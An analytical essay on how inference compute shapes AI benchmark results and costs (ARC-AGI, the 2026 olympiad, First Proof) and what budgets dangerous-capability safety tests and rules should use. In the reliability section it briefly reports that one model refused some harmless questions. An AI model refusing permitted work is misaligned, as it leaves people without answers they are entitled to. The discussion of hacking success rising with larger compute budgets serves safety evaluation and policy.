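*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) treats the loss as a trade-off. The model's probability is spread over several strategies, and training moves it towards those that work most often. Suppose strategy A solves eight problems out of ten and strategy B solves the other two. A model that uses A 60% of the time and B 40% gets 56% right on one try. If training raises the use of A to 95%, the score on one try rises to 77%. With ten tries, though, the untrained model solves 99.9% of the problems and the trained model solves 88%, because the trained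 model uses B only 5% of the time.

Liu proves that if each strategy is the only one that solves some of the problems, any increase in the success rate on one try makes at least one problem less likely to be solved. The base model overtakes the trained one at large k only if the hardest problems also become less likely to be solved. The proof is sound under its assumptions, but Liu's stronger conclusion, that reinforcement learning cannot widen what a model can do, is built into the set-up, where training can only reweight strategies the base model already has. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a planned sequence of problems can take a model beyond its base.

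Much of the disagreement is about what "ability" means. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from 0.01% to 50%, pass@k at a large enough k hardly changes, yet the trained model can solve the problem in a sense that the base model couldn't. Yue and colleagues have good evidence that the training they studied did little to expand the set of problems a model can solve given many attempts, at least on mathematics and code with fairly small models. This shows that the training added little ability only if ability means being able to solve a problem given many attempts. Pass@k is still useful for predicting what training could achieve because, as *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) points out, reinforcement learning can only reinforce a right answer that the model sometimes produces.

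### Reach and reliability

The headline systems of 2024 and 2025 were impressive mainly because they solved problems that few people had expected a model to solve at all. People who use a model for work often care more about whether it gets something right every time. A good selector can make a system reliable on some problems that the model solves only in some of its attempts, but even a model with very high scores can be unreliable.

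*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, without tools. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would be right on all 16 tries if it answered each variant in a group four times.

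| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four tries | Right on all 16 tries in a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 80.5% |

The five best models got 96% to 98% right on one try but averaged 86% when every try had to be right. The lower-ranked Claude Opus 5.5 got 91.2% on one try and 63.0% when all 16 tries had to be right, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

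Kelly and colleagues conclude that the top models rarely lack the underlying capability, since each of these five solves at least one question in essentially every group. This measure is generous, because one success on any of the four variants is enough. But on individual questions, GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes must be concentrated on a few that it gets wrong nearly every time. If its mistakes were spread evenly, it would get all 16 tries right only about 70% of the time, but it does so 92.4% of the time. Three more tries raise its score by just 0.1 points. On the questions it nearly always gets wrong, a vote would pick the wrong answer, and even a perfect selector would almost never have a correct answer to choose.

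Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model got wrong in all six attempts. The other half comes from questions that the model sometimes got right, and only this half is clearly due to unreliability.

The test probably makes the models look less reliable than they are on everyday questions, because its makers kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had answered wrong. It also doesn't show that people are more reliable, because people answered only the original question in each group and were never asked to get 16 in a row right. Of their answers, 90.8% were right, even though the makers had already dropped questions that fewer than three of four people solved.

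Extra reasoning improved reliability much more on some kinds of question than on others. Moving Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort raised the share of questions it got right on all 16 tries from 55.1% to 97.5% for mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% for questions about images. Most of the wrong answers across the 18 models came from misreading a picture, which longer reasoning doesn't do much to fix.

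## How long do such results stay expensive?

Results like o3-preview's 88% did not stay expensive for long. Within a year, OpenAI was selling a model that beat that score for about $12 per task, and in July 2026 publicly available models earned full marks on a new olympiad for around $50 or less. So one argument for treating o3-preview's score as the work of a separate system, that almost nobody could have afforded to run it, soon stopped holding. But the cheaper models were new, so their prices don't show that o3-preview could have done as well cheaply. The biggest budgets now go to harder problems.

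### o3-preview's score for under a dollar

In December 2025, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had scored about 90% on ARC-AGI-1 for roughly $12 per task. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, from the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares this with roughly $4,500 per task for o3-preview's 88% a year earlier. About six months later, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores for an Anthropic model that matched o3-preview for less than a dollar.

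| Date | Model and setting | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 88% | About $4,560 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 65.7% | $0.51 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | About 90% | About $12 |
| Around June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | 88.0% | $0.67 |
| Around June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, max effort | 92.5% | $2.33 |

The cost fell about 380-fold from o3-preview to GPT-5.2 Pro. That figure depends on an assumed price for o3-preview, which was never sold. The fall would be 285-fold at o1's price and 2,850-fold at o1-pro's, so it is large whichever price is right. The cost fell another 18-fold from GPT-5.2 Pro to Opus 4.8 at low effort, and both of those models had actual prices. Opus 4.8 is also cheaper than the people ARC Prize hired, who cost about $5 per task.

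By November 2026, ARC-AGI-1 could no longer separate the best models. ARC Prize's results table lists ten entries tied for the top score of 98.5%, the first of them Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June. The table doesn't list costs, but some of the models near o3-preview's level are small. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters going by its name, scored 87.5% in August, the same as o3-preview's high-compute score.

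### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

On ARC-AGI-2, scores have risen sharply at roughly the same price. In April 2025, the released o3 scored 2.9% at medium effort for $2.52 per task. About fourteen months later, Opus 4.8 scored 72% at high effort for $2.74. ARC Prize has no score for Opus 4.8 at max effort because the run kept timing out, as o3's had a year earlier. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%.

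ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched on 25 March 2026, went from nearly impossible to nearly solved in under six months, but the best score became more expensive. The costs below are for a whole run of the test, not for one task, and the March figures come from a copy of the launch leaderboard on the forum site Elektrine.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4, high effort | 0.3% | $5,200 |
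| Around June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | About $10,000 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Not listed |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard scaffold | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, scaffold that keeps its reasoning | 99.9% | $18,817 |

A note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* limits the leaderboard to systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Read literally, this rule would exclude every GPT-6 Astra run ARC Prize reported, since the cheapest cost $17,332.

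That cheapest run also used the highest effort setting. In the same scaffold, Astra at the "none" setting cost $23,457 and scored slightly lower. In the standard scaffold, "none" cost almost twice as much as "max" and scored 35.2% against 62.7%. ARC Prize doesn't explain why, but a model that plans well probably needs fewer moves to finish a game, and every move requires another request. At max effort, with its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. So a higher effort setting doesn't always make a run more expensive, at least when a task takes many steps.

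An outside team had scored 100% for less money in July, on an easier set of games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, a scaffold that has the model build and test a simulation of each game, at $2,986 for the public demonstration games. ARC Prize designed those games to be easier than the semi-private ones, and Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games and 1.4% on the semi-private games.

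### The 2026 olympiad

The 2026 IMO took place in Shanghai in July. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores for their AI systems, according to ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026). Xiaohongshu, a social media company known in English as RedNote, described its score as the first perfect one by a language model in the IMO's official grading process. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), the companies received the problems only after the contestants had finished, had to submit within a set period, and could not intervene while the system worked. Seven of the 666 human contestants also earned the perfect score of 42.

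RedNote's entry was closer to a product than the 2025 winners were. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that dots-note-3.0 was the lightest of three models in its family and still in beta, and that the company promised to publish its weights "in the near future". ARC Prize's results in mid-August listed a model called Dots3-Note Preview with a score of 76.8% on ARC-AGI-2. As reported in the press, neither RedNote's nor Huawei's announcement gave a cost.

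Cost figures are available for unofficial tests. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the six problems to four AI systems and reported that each scored 42 out of 42. Das put the cost of the exam at about $20 with GPT-5.6 Sol, $31 with Kimi K3 and $51 with Claude Fable 5. A year earlier, OpenAI had called its gold-medal run "very expensive", and the search that DeepSeek published in late 2025 could cost up to about $3,000 per problem.

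The gold cutoff fell from 35 in 2025 to 29 in 2026, so contestants found the 2026 problems harder on the whole. An easier exam is therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety and capability report that accompanies the model, that it wrote four solutions to each of the six problems without tools and that all 24 were accepted. This is a more demanding test than one perfect paper. If each solution had an 85% chance of being correct, all 24 would be correct only about 2% of the time. The model's success rate on problems like these is therefore probably above 85% per attempt, without anyone selecting the best attempts.

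### What a 12-cent gold medal cost

The coding-tool company Cline set out to find the cheapest possible gold. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports a score of 30 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, one point above the cutoff, at a price of $0.12. Three of its models also appear in Das's results:

| Model | Das | Cline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 for about $20 | 42 for $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 42 for about $51 | 41 for $17.20 |
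| Kimi K3 | 42 for about $31 | 35 for $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Not tested | 30 for $0.12 |

Das's costs are three to six times higher than Cline's for the same models. Different scaffolds may account for some of the gap, but Cline also used an unusual method. It ran every model several times and kept the best score on each problem, but reported the price of only the single best run, which leaves out the other attempts that contributed to the score. Cline discloses this and says that bugs in its own software made some of the repeats necessary.

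The effect can be large. Suppose a model solves each of six problems half the time and a full run costs 12 cents. One run has a 1 in 64 chance of solving all six. After five runs, there is an 83% chance that every problem has been solved at least once. The headline would probably be "a perfect score for 12 cents", although the five runs cost 60 cents and perhaps none of them was perfect. Getting one perfect run would take 64 tries on average and cost $7.68.

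A customer would also have trouble telling which attempts to keep. In Cline's test, attempts were selected using scores from graders who had a marking rubric and reference solutions. The result is therefore a kind of pass@k that relies on an answer key to select attempts.

DeepSeek V4 Flash's medal is uncertain for another reason. It earned full marks on three problems and nine points of partial credit on the other three. Two AI models graded the answers, with a third to settle disagreements, and graders have the most room to differ on partial credit. With two fewer points, it would have earned silver. GPT-5.6 Sol's result is much more secure, since Das and others also found perfect scores. Even $20 is very cheap for an olympiad gold.

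### Why the cost fell

Cheaper tokens explain little of the fall in cost on ARC-AGI-1. o3-preview's high-compute run used 57 million tokens per task, spread over 1,024 samples. GPT-5.2 Pro cost $12 per task, which would buy only 150,000 tokens at o3-pro's price of $80 per million. o3-preview used about that many tokens in three samples.

OpenAI's prices for its pro models went up afterwards. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives itemised bills from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems with unpublished solutions. One answer from GPT-5.5 Pro used about 60,000 output tokens and almost no input, and cost $11. That is roughly $180 per million tokens, more than twice o3-pro's price. The saving must therefore have come from using fewer tokens, or at least from billing for fewer, because a pro model's price may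 cover parallel chains that don't appear on the bill.

Better training reduces the number of tokens by making each attempt more likely to succeed. If a single sample is right with chance p, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of at least one right answer is

k = log(0.1) / log(1 − p), rounded up

The formula gives 230 samples for p = 0.01, 22 for p = 0.1, 4 for p = 0.5 and 1 for p = 0.9. Training that raised p from 1% to 90% would therefore cut the cost 230-fold, even if the price per token stayed the same. It would also remove the need for a selector, which must be perfect for the formula to hold.

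The best evidence that this happened comes from Google. Its January 2026 version of Deep Think needed about a hundredth of the compute to match the July 2025 version. Google measured compute rather than money, so cheaper chips and lower prices can't explain the difference.

A company can also train a new model on the output of its costly runs. It has an existing model attempt each problem hundreds of times, keeps the answers that a checker accepts, and trains the next model to write such answers directly. It pays for the search once, during training, and every later answer is cheaper. The method depends on the checker, because any wrong answers it accepts become training data. Training a new model this way is an obvious use for a configuration too expensive to sell, but OpenAI and Google have not disclosed how much of their progress came from it.

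Better scaffolds can lower the cost without new training. When ARC Prize preserved GPT-6 Astra's reasoning between requests, the model used 49% fewer tokens than in the standard scaffold on the games it solved in both, and runs were about 3.7 times faster. Much of the model's work in the standard scaffold had evidently been reconstructing its earlier reasoning.

Cheaper hardware also helps, but it can't have been the main cause of a 380-fold fall in one year. Even if the cost of computing had halved in that time, other causes would have to account for the remaining factor of 190.

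### What the cheaper models leave open

Cheaper hardware or a better scaffold lowers the cost of running the original model, but new training produces a different model and doesn't make the old one cheaper to run.

Training clearly accounts for much of the improvement over o3-preview. At o3-pro's price, $12 would have bought two or three o3-preview samples per task. Six samples scored 76%, so two or three would probably have scored somewhat less. GPT-5.2 Pro scored about 90% for the same $12. The newer model was therefore ahead by roughly 14 points or more at equal cost, and no change in how people ran o3-preview could have produced GPT-5.2 Pro's weights.

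The fact that a cheap model could do the same a year later doesn't show that o3-preview already had the later model's ability. In the notation used earlier, the evidence consists of S(old weights, large budget) and S(new weights, small budget), and neither determines S(old weights, small budget). The price would have fallen in much the same way whether training had made an existing ability more reliable or added a new one.

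The same goes for the olympiad. OpenAI's researchers were right to expect the ability to reach ordinary products: about a year later, in 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 points for a few dollars. That score doesn't show that OpenAI's 2025 model could have solved problem 6 with a better scaffold.

### The largest runs get larger

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar reward. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits the proof to an internal system. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026).

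That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a hundred years of work for one agent running without a break. ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the computing cost in the millions of dollars, which would mean a few dollars per agent-hour. It also describes the model as unreleased and "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra. So the situation of December 2024 had returned at a larger scale, with a headline result, an unreleased model and a configuration that hardly anyone could pay for. (Credit for the proof is disputed. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge allege that their own earlier research, which they had entered into OpenAI's coding tool Codex, may have influenced it. If it did, the computing bill leaves out some of what the proof cost.)

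A month later, OpenAI released 372 results that solved or made progress on open problems. Almost all came from a single agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. Probably few if any of these problems were as hard as Navier–Stokes, but the results suggest that much research mathematics already didn't require a large swarm of agents.

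As with Cline's 12 cents, the price per success leaves out the failures. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, or eleven for every result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result cost about $1,100 to $11,000. OpenAI had released another ten results in August, at under $2,000 each. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, pointed out that the company didn't mention how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

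Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* reports a test that counts every failure. Each of five AI models attempted 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with the same scaffold and a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. If Astra used its whole budget, it cost about $10,000 per solved problem. Bloom had picked the problems for their interest and difficulty, so they were probably harder than the average one on OpenAI's list.

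First Proof shows how the price of the best available result compares with the price of simply asking a model. It tested OpenAI's strongest public model on its own, and also inside ProofCouncil, a scaffold from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University in which the main model can consult several others. First Proof (2026) gives results for October that can be set beside those for June:

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
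|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model alone | 5 of 10 for $117 | 7 of 10 for $36 |
| ProofCouncil | 7 of 10 for about $3,200 | 9 of 10 for $1,888 |
| ProofCouncil's cost relative to the model alone | 27 times | 52 times |

(The June scores are approximate, because a few proofs were on the borderline between minor and major errors.)

In October, GPT-6 Astra alone matched ProofCouncil's June score for about a ninetieth of the money. The ratio is rough because the two rounds used different problems, but the price of a given score fell as it had on ARC-AGI-1, here within four months. ProofCouncil's scaffold still solved two more problems in October than the model alone, and each of those extra proofs cost more than $900. The scaffold's price relative to the model's had nearly doubled since June.

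Expensive attempts often fail. In June, ProofCouncil spent $951 on a metric geometry problem on which no system made substantial progress. The model alone also failed, at a cost of $10. A scaffold from the University of California, Los Angeles, spent $637 on a probability problem and submitted a proof that relied on a false claim. In Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, Mohammed Abouzaid, one of First Proof's organisers, worries about grant proposals with large budget lines for tokens.

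A large budget also can't make up for a weaker model. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists Humanize, one of the October entrants, as running on Kimi K3, the model that earned full marks on the 2026 olympiad in Das's test. Humanize spent about $2,000, slightly more than ProofCouncil, and every proof it submitted contained major errors.

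## Which configuration should safety tests cover?

AI companies test new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, and use the results to decide on safeguards. Which configuration they should test depends on which of the three readings of a headline score they accept. If the score describes the released model, they should test the product at its highest setting. If it belongs to the whole configuration, they should test every configuration that someone might run. If it shows what the weights can do, they should look for the best result anyone could get from those weights.

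If a model breaks into a server in one attempt out of twenty, someone who can pay for a hundred attempts will almost certainly get in. A single-attempt test badly understates what that person could do, though a test with a hundred attempts would overstate the risk from someone who tries once.

The method for choosing among samples matters here too. A hacker knows at once whether a break-in worked, so failed attempts waste only time and money. Someone with a hundred sets of instructions for growing a virus has no easy way to find the one that works, so extra samples help much less.

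Even "the product as sold" can include several configurations. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that sends each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, with smaller versions taking over when a user reaches a usage limit. OpenAI's staff can presumably use the strongest setting without a usage limit.

### Hacking tests with larger budgets

The best measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests from March 2026, run with the security company Irregular. AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its private hacking tasks. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

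Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That gain, about 5 points per doubling, could take the model past a danger threshold.

A run at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so even a lone hacker could afford many of them. o3-preview's high setting used a similar number of tokens per task but cost thousands of dollars per task. However, AISI's count includes the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes, and reading is much cheaper.

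McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended this work to 12 models and seven benchmarks, though not every model took every test. Each model made five attempts per task. When an attempt grew too long for the model to hold in view, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary. On the five benchmarks outside hacking, McFadyen and colleagues compared the usual budget with a much larger one:

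| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (12 problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

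The two software tests already had large compute budgets, so small gains there are unsurprising. HealthBench is more informative. A budget about 600 times larger made almost no difference there, so extra compute evidently doesn't raise every kind of score.

On 71 hacking tasks, by contrast, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues also tested five models on The Last Ones, a simulated network attack with 32 steps. Three were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, apparently because the attack was too hard for it, and the much newer Claude Mythos Preview had levelled off because it was already completing most of the steps.

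These scores count an attempt as successful if any answer submitted during it was right, so they resemble pass@k. That is realistic for hacking, where an attacker can tell whether a break-in worked, but less so for exam questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each one was right, but only 9 without that feedback. Even a rich user would therefore not get the full gain without an answer key.

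In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported the effect as time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation if the longest task in AISI's tests takes 12 hours, as ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports.

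The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI had estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months when models had 2.5 million tokens. With 50 million tokens, the trend for models from the past year is about 60% steeper, which would mean a doubling roughly every three months.

AISI doesn't claim that this applies to every task. Results from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, suggest that performance on some software tasks doesn't benefit in the same way.

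### What the EU's code requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models, and the people who led the drafting gave o3 as an example. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, hosts the text online as *Safety & Security Chapter*.

The Code requires companies to use state-of-the-art methods that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation", which means failing to bring out the best performance a model is capable of. It gives "adapting test-time compute" as one such method but sets no token budget. At a minimum, a company has to elicit as much from the model as the relevant misusers could, and test it in the way the company expects people to use it.

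These two minimums can require different budgets. A company that sells a pro mode should test it, because customers will use it. If one of its risk scenarios involves a well-funded criminal group, the company should also test at that group's budget, even if no ordinary customer would spend that much.

The Code doesn't define how much such a group could spend on inference, but its rules on protecting weights from theft describe attackers with up to €1 million for one operation. At o3-pro's price, that would have paid for o3-preview's high setting on more than 200 tasks, if OpenAI had put that configuration on sale.

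Other provisions require that evaluation teams have enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and that companies leave a safety margin for abilities their tests may have missed. A company must also update its safety report if the case for accepting the risks no longer holds; one example given is an "increase in inference compute". If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before selling the changed version.

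The Code's main gap is in its coverage of models that stay inside the company. It requires the full assessment before a model goes on the market, but only lighter tests earlier in development, at points the company chooses. OpenAI never sold o3-preview and doesn't appear to have sold its 2025 olympiad model, so the Code would probably have required only the lighter tests for both. The AI Office, which oversees the Code, will review it at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

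### What the companies tested

Companies also have their own safety frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all link safeguards to dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind's framework sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a serious risk without extra protection, and lower alert thresholds meant to give early warning.

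Google used this framework to test the public version of Deep Think. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the company ran full evaluations because Deep Think had "exceptional differences" from the Gemini 2.5 Pro models it had already tested. Deep Think reached the alert threshold for helping a poorly resourced attacker with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google could not rule out that the model had also reached the critical level, so the company released it with additional safeguards.

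That alert rested mainly on the judgement of experts who probed the model, not on a benchmark score. Google's hacking tests relied less on judgement. Deep Think had ten attempts at each of 13 hard challenges and solved three at least once. The model already runs parallel lines of reasoning within each attempt, so repeating the attempts widened the search further.

Google tested a preliminary version of Deep Think with a slightly different prompt and different settings for long answers, and judged that neither difference mattered. Its results don't show how much of the danger came from extra compute, because Deep Think had also received additional training and Google didn't report what the same weights could do with less thinking.

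The card also indicates that the public model was trained with the same kind of extra reinforcement learning and mathematics corpus that Google had listed for its gold-medal olympiad system. The two may therefore have differed less in training, and more in compute, than the olympiad announcement suggested.

The card reports no safety tests of the gold version. The mathematicians and academics who received that version were unlikely to misuse it, so not publishing a separate report is defensible if the concern is misuse by outsiders. But Google's own staff had access to a stronger configuration than the one the card covers.

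For o3-pro, OpenAI instead referred readers to o3's safety report because both products used the same underlying model. That reasoning holds only if the tests of o3 used about as much compute as o3-pro does, or if extra compute makes no difference to performance on the dangerous tasks. AISI's later results make the second condition doubtful for hacking.

Repeated attempts can partly make up for not testing a pro mode directly. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight companies disclosed about extra compute in their tests:

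| Company and model | Extra compute reported |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flexible token limits for hacking; five attempts on long virology tasks; extended thinking |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Twelve attempts at hacking challenges; repeated trials on AI research tasks |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts at hacking challenges; 50 retries in deception tests |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba | None mentioned |

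Choosing the best of twelve attempts with a perfect checker works at least as well as choosing from the same twelve with an imperfect one. So OpenAI's hacking tests may already cover GPT-5's pro mode if it runs twelve or fewer independent chains, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many it runs.

The companies' results are also hard to compare because the number of attempts differs. If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts at a task, a tester who allows five attempts will count the task as solved 23% of the time. That rises to 46% with twelve attempts and 92% with fifty.

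### Rules based on training compute

Some laws use training compute to determine which models need scrutiny. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs. California's AI safety law sets its threshold at 10^26. Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025) and *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (October 2025) that inference scaling makes such rules less reliable.

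The argument is that inference can partly substitute for training. Ord cites an estimate from Epoch AI that ten times more inference compute improves performance about as much as 3 to 10 times more training compute. If T is the compute used in training, k the increase in inference compute and r the gain from each tenfold increase, then

equivalent training compute = T × r^(log₁₀ k)

In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. That requires each tenfold increase in inference to match about a 5.6-fold increase in training compute (r ≈ 5.6). With r = 3, the model would perform like one trained with only about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the EU's threshold but just under California's. An attacker may need the extra compute for only a handful of tasks, so such a large increase could be affordable.

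Ord also gives the main reply, which is that performance often stops improving after inference has grown by a few orders of magnitude, so four orders may be too many. Models with more training can also use extra inference, so they will probably remain the most capable. McFadyen and colleagues' results support this, since newer models usually made better use of large budgets, and extra tokens stopped helping Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones. Ord concludes that training thresholds have become less reliable, but not that governments should drop them.

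The leaders of the Code's drafting worry instead that the EU's training threshold will cover too many models. They expected the safety chapter to apply to 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models may soon exceed the threshold. A training threshold could therefore cover many harmless models and still miss a smaller one that someone runs at great expense.

Ord considers a lower threshold for models trained to use a lot of inference, though this would complicate the rules. Another option is to regulate models by what they can do with a large inference budget. EU law already lets the AI Office designate a model based on its capabilities, while California would have to change its law. The second option seems better, but it would make the law depend on the same tests whose budgets are in dispute.

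### Four remedies, applied to o3 and Deep Think

The easiest remedy is to publish the cost next to the score. ARC Prize did this for o3-preview, so readers could see that the 88% score cost far more than the 76% score. Irregular suggests reporting cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. By that measure, at o3-pro's price, o3-preview cost about $35 per solved task at the low setting and $5,200 at the high one.

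The low setting is therefore probably the one to test for ordinary users. But an attacker with a single valuable target cares whether the model can do that task at all. Moving from the low to the high setting cost about $38,000 for each additional task solved, which could be cheap for an attack worth millions. Google published neither tokens nor costs for its two versions of Deep Think, so nobody outside the company can calculate this for them.

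McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing at several budgets and publishing the whole curve of results. For o3-preview, hacking and biology tests at 1, 6 and 1,024 samples would have shown whether the extra samples that helped with puzzles also helped with anything dangerous. OpenAI would have had to repeat the tests on the released o3, which had different weights. For Deep Think, tests with the gold version's compute could have shown whether the model reached the critical level that Google could not rule out when it was given hours to think.

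Extrapolating from small tests would cost less than running high-compute ones, and AISI is working on ways to do it, but the technique is not yet reliable. For example, o3-preview's two scores fit both a steady rise and a curve that has already flattened. The accuracy of Google's olympiad system eventually levelled off, so a straight line through its early results would have overestimated its later ones.

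Extrapolation can also underestimate what a model can do. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who used smaller budgets and counted only completed attacks would have recorded none. Counting completed steps, as McFadyen and colleagues did, gives an earlier warning.

Retesting after release catches changes that no earlier test could have covered. When OpenAI added o3-pro in June 2025, two months after o3, it kept the same weights but made more compute available. The Code, published a month later, lists this kind of change as a possible reason for a new assessment. Google tested Deep Think separately before release, so retesting would have added less in that case, unless Google later gave subscribers more thinking time.

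Outsiders can raise a model's abilities too. Dang and colleagues' scaffold roughly tripled Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on hard proofs months after Google had released the model. If someone builds a scaffold that does the same for hacking, a company that controls access to its model can add safeguards or restrict use. If the company has already published the weights, retesting can still show what the model can now do, but the company can't impose those limits on downloaded copies.
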